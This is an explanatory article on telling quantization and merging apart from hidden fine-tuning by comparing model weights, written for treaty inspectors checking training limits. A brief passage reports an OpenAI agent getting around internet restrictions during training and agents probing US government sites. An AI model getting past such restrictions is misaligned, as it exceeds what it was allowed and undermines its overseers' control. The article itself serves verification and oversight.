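# Telling quantization and merging from hidden fine-tuning by comparing model weights

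## What the inspector has to decide

A large language model is stored as a long list of numbers called weights, and a checkpoint is a saved copy of all of them at one moment. Training changes the weights so that the model behaves differently. Developers also change weights without training, by compressing a model to fit smaller hardware or averaging several models into one. Comparing two checkpoints number by number is a way to find out which of these happened.

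Suppose a rule restricts training but not compression or merging. A developer releases one checkpoint in March and another in June. The June file is smaller, and nearly every number in it differs from March. In a note with the release, the developer says the model was "only quantized", meaning that software rounded the weights to fewer digits. Rounding alone can change nearly every number, so these differences don't prove that the model was trained. The inspector has to decide whether rounding accounts for all of the change or whether somebody also trained the model between the two releases.

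### Where the question comes up

No treaty limiting AI training is in force, but there are drafts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, sets one out article by article. It defines a training run as any computation that optimizes a model's parameters by gradient-based "or other search/learning methods", and lists fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as examples. Post-training means any training run after the first large one, plus all training of models older than the agreement. The draft prohibits post-training above 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure computing work) and requires approval for any training run above 10²². The weights of many powerful older models are already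 public and nobody can stop people from running them, so the draft restricts large modifications instead.

That list of examples includes neither quantization nor merging. Plain rounding seems to fall outside the definition because it optimizes nothing. But some quantizers search for the rounding that changes the model's output least, and some merging tools search for the best proportions for combining models. A strict reader could call both kinds of search training, so a real treaty would have to settle the point in an annex.

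A cap on computation is also hard to check, because weights contain no record of the FLOP used to train them. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token (a word or piece of a word). For a model with 70 billion weights, 10²² FLOP allows training on roughly 24 billion tokens, and much fine-tuning uses far less. A small hidden fine-tune might therefore not break any training limit under the draft by Scher and colleagues. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals and found that only this draft sets a hard cap on post-training compute. A proposal by Miotti and colleagues would require a licence for modifications that increase a model's capabilities, with no FLOP threshold, so even a small training run could matter.

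European law is even vaguer. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act can give a company that fine-tunes someone else's model the duties of a provider, but doesn't define fine-tuning technically. The Commission's guidelines use a threshold of one third of the training compute, which may miss techniques that use little compute but change behaviour a lot.

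Companies also make their own promises, such as pausing training. In September 2026 an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around the company's internet restrictions. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. It resumed reinforcement learning on October 1, eleven days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a narrower pause earlier that summer. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, then restarted smaller runs while keeping the largest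 planned one on hold. OpenAI expects to pause again, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). To check such a promise from weights, an outsider would need a copy from the day the pause began, because weights carry no dates and a comparison can at best show that training happened somewhere between two checkpoints.

People already do this work only in disputes over parentage. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a report on a tool that compares samples of two models' weights, describes several. In July 2025 an anonymous group published a correlation of 0.927 between layer-by-layer statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated models score about 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's, the analysis disappeared from the web, and no neutral party could rerun it. *Unsupervised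 Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, lack information about their heritage, so many more such disputes could arise.

### What can change a weight

Most of a model's weights are in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that the model multiplies its inputs by. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, −0.2) and (0.1, 0.3) turns the input (1, 2) into (0.1, 0.7). One matrix in a model with seven billion weights may have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights.

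The number format determines how precisely a file stores each weight. Float32 uses 32 bits per weight and keeps about seven significant digits, so 0.1234 stays 0.1234 for practical purposes. Bfloat16, a common format for released models, uses 16 bits and keeps between two and three significant digits, so 0.1234 becomes 0.12354, the nearest value the format can hold.

**Quantization** goes further and rounds weights to a small set of allowed values. Each weight is stored as a code, a small integer that records which allowed value it takes. Four bits give sixteen codes. In a simple scheme, a block of neighbouring weights shares one step, the distance between allowed values. With a step of 0.02, the weight 0.1234 is stored as code 6, which decodes to 0.12.

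A **merge** computes a checkpoint from two or more others without training. If one model has 0.50 at some position and another has 0.54, an even average gives 0.52. Another common recipe works with task vectors, a task vector being a fine-tuned model's weights minus those of its base. For a base B and fine-tuned models Wᵢ, the merged weights are

W = B + Σ λᵢ(Wᵢ − B),

where the λᵢ are proportions that the developer picks. With 0.50 in the base, 0.53 and 0.48 in two fine-tuned models, and both proportions at 1, the merge has 0.51.

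**Fine-tuning** is further training of an existing model. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers supply questions with the answers they want, and software shifts each weight slightly in the direction that makes those answers more likely. For example, with a gradient of 3 and a learning rate of 0.00001, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.49997. Reinforcement learning instead scores answers the model produces itself. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice, so that with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure its average score is 0.25. One common scheme then adjusts the weights to make each successful answer more likely, with strength 0.75, and each failed answer less likely, with strength 0.25. Both procedures make a very large number of small shifts, and an inspector can't tell from any single weight which procedure moved it.

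**LoRA** is a fine-tuning method that restricts the change in each matrix to the product of two thin matrices. For example, the column (1, 2) times the row (0.01, 0.03) gives a matrix with rows (0.01, 0.03) and (0.02, 0.06), where the second row is twice the first. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, two factors of width 8 hold 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

Engineers also say "merge" when they add a finished LoRA update to the base weights. That operation is arithmetic too, but the update it adds comes from training. An inspector who reads "merged" in a declaration has to find out which kind of merge the developer means.

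### Measuring the difference

Everything starts from the weight difference Δ, the observed checkpoint minus the declared parent, weight by weight. For a quantized file the inspector first turns the codes back into ordinary numbers. The simplest summary is the relative size

r = ‖Δ‖ / ‖W‖,

where W is the parent's weights and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. Take a parent with two weights, (3, 4), and an observed checkpoint (3.04, 3.97). The difference is (0.04, −0.03), its length is 0.05, the parent's length is 5, and r is 1%. Horwitz and colleagues use a close relative: they average the length of Δ over the layers, without dividing by the size of the weights.

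Published comparisons often give a cosine instead, the cosine of the angle between the two lists of weights. It is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 for unrelated models. Cosines close to 1 are hard to read, because 0.998 and 0.9998 look like the same number. Converting them into relative sizes helps. If Δ stands at right angles to W, then W + Δ has length ‖W‖√(1 + r²) by Pythagoras, and

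cos = ‖W‖² / (‖W‖ · ‖W‖√(1 + r²)) = 1/√(1 + r²) ≈ 1 − r²/2.

Solving for r gives

r ≈ √(2(1 − cos)).

In the two-weight example, the cosine is 0.99995 and the formula correctly gives 1%. The formula assumes that the change is at a right angle to the existing weights. This is reasonable when the change is unrelated to them, since two random directions in a space of 16.8 million dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.0002. The assumption fails when an operation shrinks or stretches all the weights together. For example, doubling every weight leaves the cosine at exactly 1, although r is 100%.

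Bin Adil and Aamir report a cosine of 0.998 between a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B and its parent, which converts to a change of about 6%. For Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a real fine-tune of Meta's Llama 2, the cosine is 0.9998, or a change of about 2%. Compression therefore moved the weights about three times as far as training did. An inspector cannot infer fine-tuning from a large difference or rule it out from a small one. Bin Adil and Aamir also say that at four bits and below, rounding noise and light fine-tuning produce changes in the same range.

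Two differences of equal size can have different ranks. Any matrix is a sum of simple matrices, each a column times a row, and the singular values give their sizes. The rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. A difference with one singular value of 1 and a difference with a hundred of 0.1 have the same overall size, but the first has rank 1 and the second rank 100. A LoRA fine-tune of rank 8 changes each matrix by a difference of rank at most 8, while rounding errors usually spread over all the available ranks. In practice, saving a file rounds the numbers again and adds tiny singular values, so Horwitz and colleagues count only those above a threshold.

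The last measure is the share of weights that did not change at all. A developer who trains only some of the layers leaves the others identical, whereas quantizing the whole model to 4 bits would be unlikely to do so. But the count depends on the number format. In bfloat16, which has no value between 0.49805 and 0.5, a weight that training moves from 0.5 to 0.49997 is rounded back to 0.5, so a trained checkpoint can contain many weights that look untouched. The count can also confirm a developer's honest account of the training. *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026), a paper on narrowly targeted fine-tuning, recomputed every adapted value in its released checkpoints from the base model and the saved adapter (the file that holds the trained change), and compared the results with the released files. At every checkpoint, the number of changed values matched the training log.

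### Related, earlier, or trained

An inspector comparing two checkpoints can ask whether they are related, which came first, and whether anyone trained the model in between. Most published work answers the first question. Order is harder to determine because the distance between two checkpoints is the same in either direction. Horwitz and colleagues looked for a statistic that moves in one direction during training and chose kurtosis, which measures how many extreme values a set of numbers has. In their experiments, it rose during pre-training and fell during fine-tuning, so an inspector using this method needs to know beforehand which kind of training took place. Order matters because a developer could name an already trained checkpoint as the "parent", and a quantized copy of it would then match perfectly.

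The rule depends on whether anyone trained the model in between, and no published study seems to have measured how well comparing weights can detect that training when the developer denies it. The Nous-Hermes case shows why results on whether models are related can't fill this gap. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool named the correct parent but then classed the model as a quantized copy, because its cosine similarity exceeded 0.999 and the two files used different 16-bit formats. Their benchmark counts that as a success because it scores only parentage, but an inspector enforcing a limit on training would have missed the fine-tuning. The relative size of the difference would have been a warning, since converting to bfloat16 changes no weight by more than about 0.4% of its own value and the measured difference was around 2%. Bin Adil and Aamir acknowledge that telling quantization from fine-tuning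 requires a test on the difference itself.

A miss of this kind is one of two errors the inspector can make. The other is a false accusation, in which an honest developer who used an unusual quantizer is accused of secret training. Bin Adil and Aamir consider false accusation the worst failure of a tool like theirs, and they set its thresholds to avoid it even if that means missing true cases. This is sensible for a public website that scans strangers' models. Governments that signed a treaty because they distrust each other may well prefer to miss fewer training runs, even if they have to investigate more honest developers. For any given test, moving the threshold makes one error rarer and the other more common, so somebody has to choose the threshold before the first inspection.

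This assumes that the inspector has both complete checkpoints and a written declaration. The declaration names the parent, the operation, the software and its version, and the settings. For a merge, it also lists every model used and the proportions. For a quantizer that uses sample text, it includes that text. The inspector has no training logs and no access to the developer's computers. Existing drafts do not clearly provide even this much. Scher and colleagues would require states to hand over checkpoints on request for training runs above 10²² FLOP, but if a developer says that no training took place, there is no declared run to which that clause could apply. Their article on monitoring chips does allow inspectors to re-run declared workloads, which could include a declared quantization.

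## Confirming the parent and lining up the weights

The weight difference shows what changed only if the observed checkpoint comes from the declared parent and both files store corresponding weights in the same positions. If two unrelated models have weights of about the same overall magnitude, their cosine is near 0, which puts the relative size r of their difference near 141% (√2). A copy of the parent with its rows in a different order can give nearly the same figure.

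People who compared Reflection 70B with Meta's models had trouble confirming its parent. Its developer, Matt Shumer, released it in September 2024 as a fine-tune of Llama 3.1 70B. In *Weight diff visualization*, the Hugging Face user yumemio passed on a claim from Reddit that the original upload apparently came from the older Llama 3, and asked somebody to check a later upload, ref_70_e3. Another user compared the first ten layers of ref_70_e3 with both Meta models and concluded that it looked like a LoRA fine-tune of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Both claims can be right, because they concern different uploads. The model card for the replacement, *Reflection Llama-3.1 70B*, also gives Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the parent and describes the upload as the "new, working version".

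Neither finding is strong. The one about Llama 3 is second-hand, and the one about Llama 3.1 rests on plots of ten of the model's 80 layers. The user who made the plots also noticed tiny differences in the normalization weights, which rescale the numbers passing between layers, and attributed them to the conversion of two 16-bit formats to 32 bits. But that conversion is exact, so any rounding must have happened earlier, when somebody saved the weights. File names are weak evidence too. One user opened a thread on Hugging Face to report that ref_70_e3 and an upload labelled "ep2-working" were the same, although the names suggest different stages of training. An inspector can avoid this confusion by recording a cryptographic hash of every file (a short string that changes if anybody alters a single bit) and quoting it with every result.

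### How the same model can have different weights

Most language models are transformers, which consist of stacked layers. Each layer has an attention part, which uses query, key, value and output matrices to combine information from different words, and a feed-forward part, which processes each word separately. The names of these matrices depend on the software. For example, the first query matrix of a Llama model is `model.layers.0.self_attn.q_proj.weight` in Hugging Face's format and `blk.0.attn_q.weight` in GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses. A script that looks for identical names would miss this match and might silently skip the matrix. The inspector needs a table that translates between the two sets of names, and should check that every matrix in one file has a counterpart of the same shape in the other.

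Converting a Llama model to GGUF also reorders rows in the query and key matrices. Both formats encode a word's position by rotating pairs of the numbers these matrices produce, but they pair them differently. With four rows, Hugging Face's layout pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, while GGUF's pairs neighbours, so the converter writes the rows in the order 1, 3, 2, 4. An inspector who overlooks this will see large changes in every query and key matrix and only rounding errors elsewhere. Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce that pattern, and undoing the reordering removes it.

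The feed-forward part allows more freedom. It multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by another matrix. The numbers in between are the hidden units, and their order is arbitrary. Take a tiny network with one input x, two hidden units and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, 2x), h₂ = max(0, −3x), y = 5h₁ + h₂.

The incoming weights are (2, −3) and the outgoing weights are (5, 1). Swapping the two units gives (−3, 2) and (1, 5). Both versions output 10 for x = 1 and 3 for x = −1, because the sum has the same two terms in a different order. But all four weights have changed, with a relative difference of √(82/39), or 145%, and a cosine of about −0.05, so the two copies look unrelated.

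Reciprocal rescaling can also change the weights without changing the output. If we multiply the incoming weight of h₁ by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the weights change from 2 and 5 to 20 and 0.5, but the network still outputs 10 for x = 1. The output stays the same because max(0, 20x) is 10 times max(0, 2x), and the smaller outgoing weight cancels that increase. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) points out that rescaling fails for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model that uses a smoother function. Llama models compute each hidden unit as a product of two numbers, one from a "gate" matrix and one from an "up" matrix, and the up matrix can be rescaled in the same way. Some quantizers do this to protect important weights from rounding.

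Other quantizers rotate the weights before rounding them, which spreads unusually large values over many positions and makes the rounding errors smaller. A 45-degree rotation, for example, turns the pair (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). Matching rotations elsewhere in the model cancel the effect, so the rotated model computes exactly what the original did until its weights are rounded. In most current models the quantizer must first multiply the learned normalization scales into the neighbouring matrices, because otherwise the rotations wouldn't cancel.

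An inspector can repeat a declared rotation or rescaling on the parent before subtracting. If the declaration leaves out the rotation, the inspector should be able to work it out from the embedding tables, which hold one row of numbers for each token, because the same rotation turns every row of the parent's table into the matching row of the observed one. For shuffled hidden units, the inspector computes the cosine between every row of one matrix and every row of the other, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. If the declared software does no shuffling, an unexplained shuffle already contradicts the declaration.

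Thakur and Khoury tested a plain comparison without this step by shuffling the hidden units in fine-tuned versions of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The cosine similarity with the base model fell by 0.93 to 0.99, although the models still computed the same function.

### Testing whether two models are related

Because the order of hidden units is arbitrary, it can serve as evidence of ancestry. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a statistical test on this idea. Training starts from random numbers, and the usual training algorithms treat all hidden units alike. If two models started from separate random numbers, unit 500 in one has no reason to resemble unit 500 in the other. In a fine-tuned copy it usually does. The test has four steps:

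1. Take the up matrix from the same layer of both models. Each row belongs to one hidden unit.
2. Pair the rows by cosine, as for undoing a shuffle.
3. Measure how closely the pairing follows the original order with Spearman's rank correlation, 1 − 6Σd²/(h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of units and d is the gap between a unit's position and its partner's.
4. Turn the correlation into a p-value, the probability of so close a match between independent models, and combine the p-values of all layers.

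With four units, the pairing 1, 2, 3, 4 gives a correlation of 1. The pairing 3, 1, 4, 2 gives a correlation of 0, because its gaps are 2, 1, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to 10. A layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 units, so even a weak tendency to keep the order would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. For all 69 related pairs, the p-value was practically zero, often too small for a 64-bit number to represent. Llama 2 and four independently trained models got unremarkable values between 0.16 and 0.60. The test still worked on Llemma, a mathematics model that had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. It also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Llama 2 70B. When the researchers trained two models on the same data from different random starting points, the p-values stayed between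 0.64 and 0.82, so shared training data alone doesn't make two models look related.

The p-values are exact only if nobody has shuffled the units since training. If someone may have, Zhu and colleagues match the two models' units twice, once by their gate values and once by their up values on sample text. Anyone who shuffles a Llama model has to move each unit's gate and up weights together, so the two matchings still agree if the models are related. This version of the test has no mathematical guarantee, but its output behaved like a p-value on the 141 unrelated model pairs and was practically zero on every related pair. It can also match individual layers, and the researchers used it to work out which layers Meta kept from Llama 3.1 8B when cutting it down to Llama 3.2 3B.

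Singular values let us compare models without pairing any units. Reordering or rotating a matrix's rows doesn't change its singular values, so the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (3, 0) both have singular values 3 and 1. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called GhostSpec that uses this property. For each layer, GhostSpec multiplies the query matrix by the key matrix and the value matrix by the output matrix, so that matching rescalings within a pair cancel. It keeps the largest singular values of each product, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and averages the squared differences between the two models. If one model has more layers, an alignment algorithm first decides which layers correspond.

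On 55 pairs, GhostSpec reached an F1 score of 0.987, where 1 means no missed relatives and no false matches. But Wang and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized the score on those same pairs, so results on new models would probably be worse. In their chart, Llama 2 13B and Qwen1.5 14B have a similarity of 0.78, even though they come from Meta and Alibaba and have no known common ancestor. Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE has a similarity of 0.93 with Qwen2.5 14B, which is consistent with the anonymous accusation of July 2025, but the 0.78 makes it weaker evidence. Unrelated models can resemble each other by chance because singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs but not in which directions.

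Thakur and Khoury's method keeps the directions and uses the residual structure of transformers, in which each part of a layer adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. They multiply a feed-forward part's outgoing matrix by its incoming matrix and call the result M, the branch product. In the two-unit network, M is the single number 5 × 2 + 1 × (−3) = 7. After the swap it is 1 × (−3) + 5 × 2 = 7, and after the rescaling it is 0.5 × 20 + 1 × (−3) = 7. M doesn't depend on the order or scale of the hidden units, so the method doesn't need to search for the right pairing.

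M can't yet establish ancestry, because training gives it a feature that unrelated models share. Its diagonal entries, which link each position of the input to the same position of the output, tend to lean the same way, usually towards negative values. In other words, M contains a multiple of the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Thakur and Khoury subtract that part:

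R = M − (tr M / d) · I,

where tr M is the sum of the diagonal, d the number of rows and I the identity matrix. If M has rows (−4, 1) and (2, −6), the diagonal averages −5 and R has rows (1, 1) and (2, −1). They then compute the cosine between the remainders R of the two models, pair up the layers that match best and average the cosines. On small GPT-2 models, removing the identity part cut the average similarity of independently trained models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

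To set a threshold, the inspector scores the parent against models of the same shape that other people trained from scratch. A model counts as related if its score against the parent is higher than all of these. With seven comparison models, the smallest possible p-value is 1/8, so a formal claim needs many more, and an unusual architecture may have none. Zhu and colleagues avoid this problem by using shuffled copies of one model for the comparison.

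Thakur and Khoury tested the score on GPT-2 models with 30 million weights, using 21 related and 24 unrelated pairs, and on public models with the same shape as Llama 2 7B. Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated one. The highest unrelated score for the small models was 0.004. For the Llama 2 models, they report in the text that all seven unrelated models scored below 0.00005, but list one at 0.0004 in their table. Both figures are far below the lowest related score of 0.336. The scores given below for the small models are averages.

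| Model compared with the original | Further training? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2, rounded to 8 or 6 bits | No | 0.999 |
| Small GPT-2, LoRA update added | Yes | 0.998 |
| Small GPT-2, fine-tuned for one pass over the data | Yes | 0.980 |
| Small GPT-2, 30–70% of weights set to zero | No | 0.937 |
| Vicuna 7B | Yes | 0.996 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Yes | 0.995 |
| CodeLlama 7B | Yes | 0.336 |
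| Small GPT-2, new model taught to imitate the original | Trained from scratch | 0.002 |

These results make a good case for using the method to test ancestry, but not to detect fine-tuning. The scores for rounding and a LoRA fine-tune differ by 0.001. Setting weights to zero, which involves no training, lowers the score more than a pass of fine-tuning does. Llama 2 Chat still scores 0.995, even though Meta trained it extensively with supervised examples and reinforcement learning.

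The score's main weakness is rotation, which changes R and so makes the score collapse even when the model computes the same function. Thakur and Khoury consider this unlikely in practice because the learned normalization scales in widely used models interfere with rotation. However, a quantizer can avoid this problem by first multiplying those scales into the neighbouring matrices, so the inspector must undo any rotation before using their score. GhostSpec's singular values should survive rotation, provided the inspector multiplies the parent's normalization scales into its matrices in the same way.

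### Working out which came first

All of these tests are symmetric, so they can't show whether the declared parent is older than the observed checkpoint. Horwitz and colleagues made an early attempt to recover the order using kurtosis. In a family of 21 models, they found a correlation of 0.99 between the distance between two models' weights and the number of fine-tuning steps separating them. Their algorithm penalizes any link that runs against the expected change in kurtosis, then searches for the family tree with the lowest total score.

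The method did poorly on a larger and more varied collection. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found in *Witness Overlap* that kurtosis correctly indicated which model was the parent in 74.4% of parent-child pairs of language models, compared with 50% for guessing. The full tree algorithm identified the original model in only three of 16 families.

Li and colleagues propose bringing in a third model from the same family, which they call a witness. Fine-tuning runs that start from the same parent usually move the weights in unrelated directions. Seen from the parent, then, the child and the witness lie in different directions. Seen from the child, the parent and the witness both lie partly back the way the child came. Li and colleagues measure this with a cosine. For a viewpoint a and two other checkpoints b and c, with θ standing for all the weights of a model,

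C(a; b, c) = ⟨θ_b − θ_a, θ_c − θ_a⟩ / (‖θ_b − θ_a‖ · ‖θ_c − θ_a‖),

where the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists position by position and adding up the results. Put the parent at (0, 0), the child at (1, 0) and the witness at (0, 1). From the parent the cosine is 0. From the child, the directions are (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), and the cosine is 0.71. The rule names the model with the lower value as the parent.

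The rule doesn't always work. Write ρ for the cosine between the child's and the witness's changes from the parent, and λ for the length of the child's change divided by the length of the witness's. The cosine seen from the parent is ρ, and the cosine seen from the child is

(λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ).

The child's value is higher exactly when ρ < λ/2. For example, if the child moved a tenth as far as the witness, ρ has to be below 0.05. In a triangle the larger angle faces the longer side, so the rule names as the parent whichever candidate lies closer to the witness. Li and colleagues average the cosine over many matrices, so their results can differ slightly from this. A witness fine-tuned from the child will therefore often give the wrong answer. With the parent at (0, 0), the child at (1, 0) and the witness at (1, 1), the rule names the child as the parent.

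Li and colleagues tested the rule on 176 language models from 16 families. With one witness, it gave the right direction for 95.3% of parent-child pairs, and averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%. In all 73 errors among the 1,542 combinations they examined with one witness, ρ exceeded λ/2. The labels come from what developers declared on Hugging Face, so some may be wrong.

It is harder to tell a parent and child from two siblings (models fine-tuned from the same parent). Li and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.898 for this task, which is the probability that the method ranks a random pair of one kind above a random pair of the other. With a threshold set on other families, accuracy averaged over the two kinds of pair was 82.4%. The errors matter if a developer names a sibling of the observed checkpoint as its parent.

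The method also needs a witness. Popular open models have hundreds of public fine-tunes, but for an unreleased model the only possible witnesses belong to the developer under inspection. If no witness exists, Li and colleagues recommend giving no answer. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use weights. It compares the probabilities each model assigns to the examples used in fine-tuning. It identified the right parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing in most of the tests. But the inspector has to know which tasks the fine-tuning might have covered, and a developer who denies any training won't provide a list.

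Rounding barely affects the direction test. When Li and colleagues rounded only the child to 8 bits, the rule was right in 794 of 800 decisions with one witness. Those children were fine-tuned models before the rounding, as were all 160 descendants in the main collection, so the experiments never compared a checkpoint that was only quantized with one that had hidden training. In the March and June example, the developer already agrees that June came from March, so confirming this leaves open whether June had hidden training. But the inspector can now compute the weight difference against the right parent with the rows in the right order.

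## Testing a claim that the model was only quantized

Once the inspector has the right parent and its rows are in order, they can check whether rounding explains the whole weight difference. The easiest claim to check is that the developer only changed the number format, for example from float16 (an older 16-bit format that keeps about three significant digits) to bfloat16. Standard software rounds each number to the nearest value the new format can hold and breaks exact ties by a fixed rule, so the same input always gives the same output. The inspector converts the declared parent the same way and compares the two files, which should match bit for bit if the claim is true. If the developer's software cut digits off instead of rounding them, a little under half of the weights would differ, so the inspector should also convert the parent that way. Mismatches that remain under both conversions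 need another explanation.

This check would have caught the fine-tuning of Nous-Hermes, which the tool by Bin Adil and Aamir missed. Training moved a typical weight by two to four times the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 values, so most of the file would have failed a bit-for-bit comparison.

### How block quantization works

Quantizing a model to 4 bits changes nearly every weight, so comparing its bits with the parent's doesn't help test the claim. The table shows a block of eight weights. The largest is 0.70, so codes from −7 to 7 cover the block with a step of 0.70/7 = 0.1. The quantizer divides each weight by the step and rounds to the nearest whole number to get its code. Multiplying the code by the step gives the restored weight. The eight weights take up 128 bits in a 16-bit format, while their codes take up 32 bits and the step another 16. The last two columns show the same block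 if the developer secretly trains the model before quantizing it.

| Parent weight | Code | Restored weight | Weight after hidden training | Code after hidden training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.115 | 1 |
| −0.32 | −3 | −0.3 | −0.315 | −3 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.047 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.700 | 7 |
| −0.18 | −2 | −0.2 | −0.172 | −2 |
| 0.27 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.245 | 2 |
| −0.61 | −6 | −0.6 | −0.612 | −6 |
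| 0.43 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.438 | 4 |

Real formats add complications. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes the blocks in GGUF files. Each block has a scale, which multiplies its codes, and some formats also store a minimum, so the allowed values need not be centred on zero. The quantizer searches for the scale that gives the smallest rounding error in the block, rather than just taking it from the largest weight. An importance matrix (statistics from running the model on sample text) can make some errors count more than others in that search.

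Other formats use a fixed table of unevenly spaced values. *Scale-QLoRA* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two, NVFP4 and MXFP4, in which each weight is its block's scale times 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with either sign. NVFP4 has blocks of 16 weights, while MXFP4 has blocks of 32 and allows only powers of two as scales. NF4, another common 4-bit format, has its own table of sixteen values.

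### Finding the grid in a restored file

A developer may publish the restored weights as an ordinary 16-bit file, without codes or scales. The inspector can usually still find the grid of allowed values, because 32 neighbouring weights from the same row have at most sixteen distinct values in a 4-bit block, whereas they are nearly all different in an unrounded model.

The inspector then sorts the distinct values and measures the gaps between them. The restored weights in the table, in order, are −0.6, −0.3, −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7. Every gap is a whole multiple of 0.1, which is the step. If no single step fits, the inspector tries the published tables at different scales. To find where blocks begin and end, the inspector slides the window along the row. The number of distinct values jumps when the window straddles two blocks, because each block has its own scale.

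Several things can make the quantization grid harder to detect. Saving the restored values in 16 bits rounds them again, so the gaps are only approximately equal. Some software sorts the columns before dividing them into blocks, which scatters a block's weights across the row. If the quantizer rotated the weights first, the grid appears only after the inspector undoes the rotation.

A grid is good evidence that rounding came last, because ordinary training afterward would have moved weights off the grid, for example from 0.3 to 0.303. But a model that was fine-tuned and then quantized lies on the same kind of grid as one that was only quantized. If the June checkpoint in the earlier example has a 4-bit grid, that shows the developer quantized it, but not whether they also trained it between March and the rounding.

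### The cell test

Each code stands for a range of possible original weights, called its cell. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on adding knowledge to a 4-bit model without changing its codes, places the edges of a cell halfway to the neighbouring allowed values. With a step of 0.1, the cell of code 3 runs from 0.25 to 0.35. The cells of the lowest and highest codes have no outer edge.

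If the developer only rounded the parent's weights to the nearest allowed value, every parent weight lies in the cell of its observed code. In the table, hidden training moved the sixth weight from 0.27 to 0.245, which changed its code from 3 to 2. The parent's 0.27 lies outside the cell of code 2, which runs from 0.15 to 0.25. Training also moved six of the other seven weights, but they stayed in their cells, so rounding erased those changes.

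The inspector has to use the scales stored in the observed file. Liu and colleagues point out that recomputing a scale, as happens when the parent is quantized afresh, can change the code of an unmodified weight. Suppose a block contains 0.70 and 0.26. With the stored step of 0.1, the second weight gets code 3. If the inspector's software picks a step of 0.106 for the same block, 0.26 becomes 2.45 steps and gets code 2, so the codes differ without any training. Using the stored scales avoids this mismatch, even if an importance matrix was used, as long as it affected only the choice of scale.

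### How many codes hidden training changes

Call the step s and the distance that training moves a weight d. Before training, the weight could be anywhere in its cell with equal probability. If d is smaller than s, the weight crosses into the next cell only if it started within d of the edge it moves towards, which has probability d/s. Averaging over all weights gives

share of changed codes ≈ (mean of |d|) / s.

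A movement longer than a step always changes the code, so for larger movements we average the smaller of |d|/s and 1. In the table, the mean movement is 0.0075 and the step is 0.1, so we expect 7.5% of the codes to change, or 0.6 out of eight, and one did.

A more realistic case has weights that follow a bell curve around zero. A block of 32 such weights spans about 4.1 standard deviations on average, where one standard deviation is the typical size of a weight. Sixteen evenly spaced values have fifteen steps between them, so each step is about 0.27 standard deviations. If training changed the weights by 2% overall, as in Nous-Hermes, and the changes also follow a bell curve, their mean size is 0.02 × √(2/π), or about 0.016. About 6% of the codes would then change (0.016/0.27). In a matrix with 16.8 million weights, about a million parent weights would lie outside their cells, while plain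 rounding to nearest on the same scales would leave none outside.

The same training barely changes the overall cosine. Rounding errors spread evenly over half a step in either direction, so their typical size is 0.27/√12, or 0.078, and the cosine with the parent is about 0.9970. Training the model before quantizing it adds a change of 0.02, roughly at right angles to the rounding error. The total becomes √(0.078² + 0.02²) = 0.0805, and the cosine falls to 0.9968. The cosines of honestly quantized copies differ by more than that. Bin Adil and Aamir tested a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, in a GGUF variant that stores some matrices with more bits, and its cosine was 0.998. Their tool labels 4-bit copies as fine-tunes, with a note that they may equally be quantized copies.

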